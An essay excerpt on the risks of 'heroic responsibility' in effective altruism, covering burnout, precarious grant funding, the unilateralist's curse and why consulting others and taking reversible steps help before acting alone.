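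Elmore still campaigns and has not concluded that she should do less, but she aims only to take "the next right action". kuhanj describes being wracked with guilt after first learning about effective altruism, and recommends meditation and taking pleasure in helping. A commenter who had meditated for years without being transformed doubts that this would work for everyone, and thinks that heroic responsibility without it could lead to burnout. These are individual accounts, so they can't show how common such problems are.

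Burnout also reduces the total work a person does. Someone who works 60-hour weeks for two years and then quits puts in less than a third of the hours of someone who works 40-hour weeks for ten. A person who feels responsible for everything may also find it hard to delegate, which makes her more isolated.

Insecure income adds to the strain. Suppose a researcher lives on six-month grants and has an 80 per cent chance of each renewal. Two years require three renewals, so her chance of avoiding a gap is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 per cent. This may also affect her judgement, because if her rent depends on the next grant, she has a reason to announce results before anyone has checked them.

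### Checks before acting alone

Someone with a bold plan can begin by asking why nobody else has carried it out. The unilateralist's curse hardly applies if nobody else has thought of it. But if twenty people could have done it and chose not to, she should find out why, ideally by asking several who disagree with one another and haven't discussed the plan together. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* offers the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Under this rule, she can form her own opinion and even defend it publicly, but let a range of opinions determine what she does.

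Reversible steps need less agreement from others. A campaigner can try a message on one audience before sending it to every legislator, and a donor can fund a project for three months before committing to three years. Waiting is often reversible too. If a finding will be just as useful next month, a researcher loses little by spending the month getting advice, but she can never withdraw a published recipe for a pathogen. Waiting does more harm when a vote or an emergency is close, so individuals should ask for advice before one is near.

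Publishing the reasoning behind a plan lets strangers find mistakes that friends have missed. But if the information is itself dangerous, sharing it widely would do the harm the plan is meant to prevent. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen such papers and consult outside advisers. An individual can similarly ask a few specialists in private, preferably including some who have no stake in publication.

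The law and ordinary morality are most useful when people feel sure that their case is an exception. kuhanj's talk is enthusiastic about heroic responsibility, but kuhanj still thinks that clever arguments for fraud or violence are usually wrong and that plainly good acts usually turn out well. Tubman was right to break the law, so obeying it can't be an absolute rule. But she hid her plans from slaveholders, and the people she led knew the danger and chose to go, whereas Bankman-Fried hid his plans from the customers whose money he was risking.
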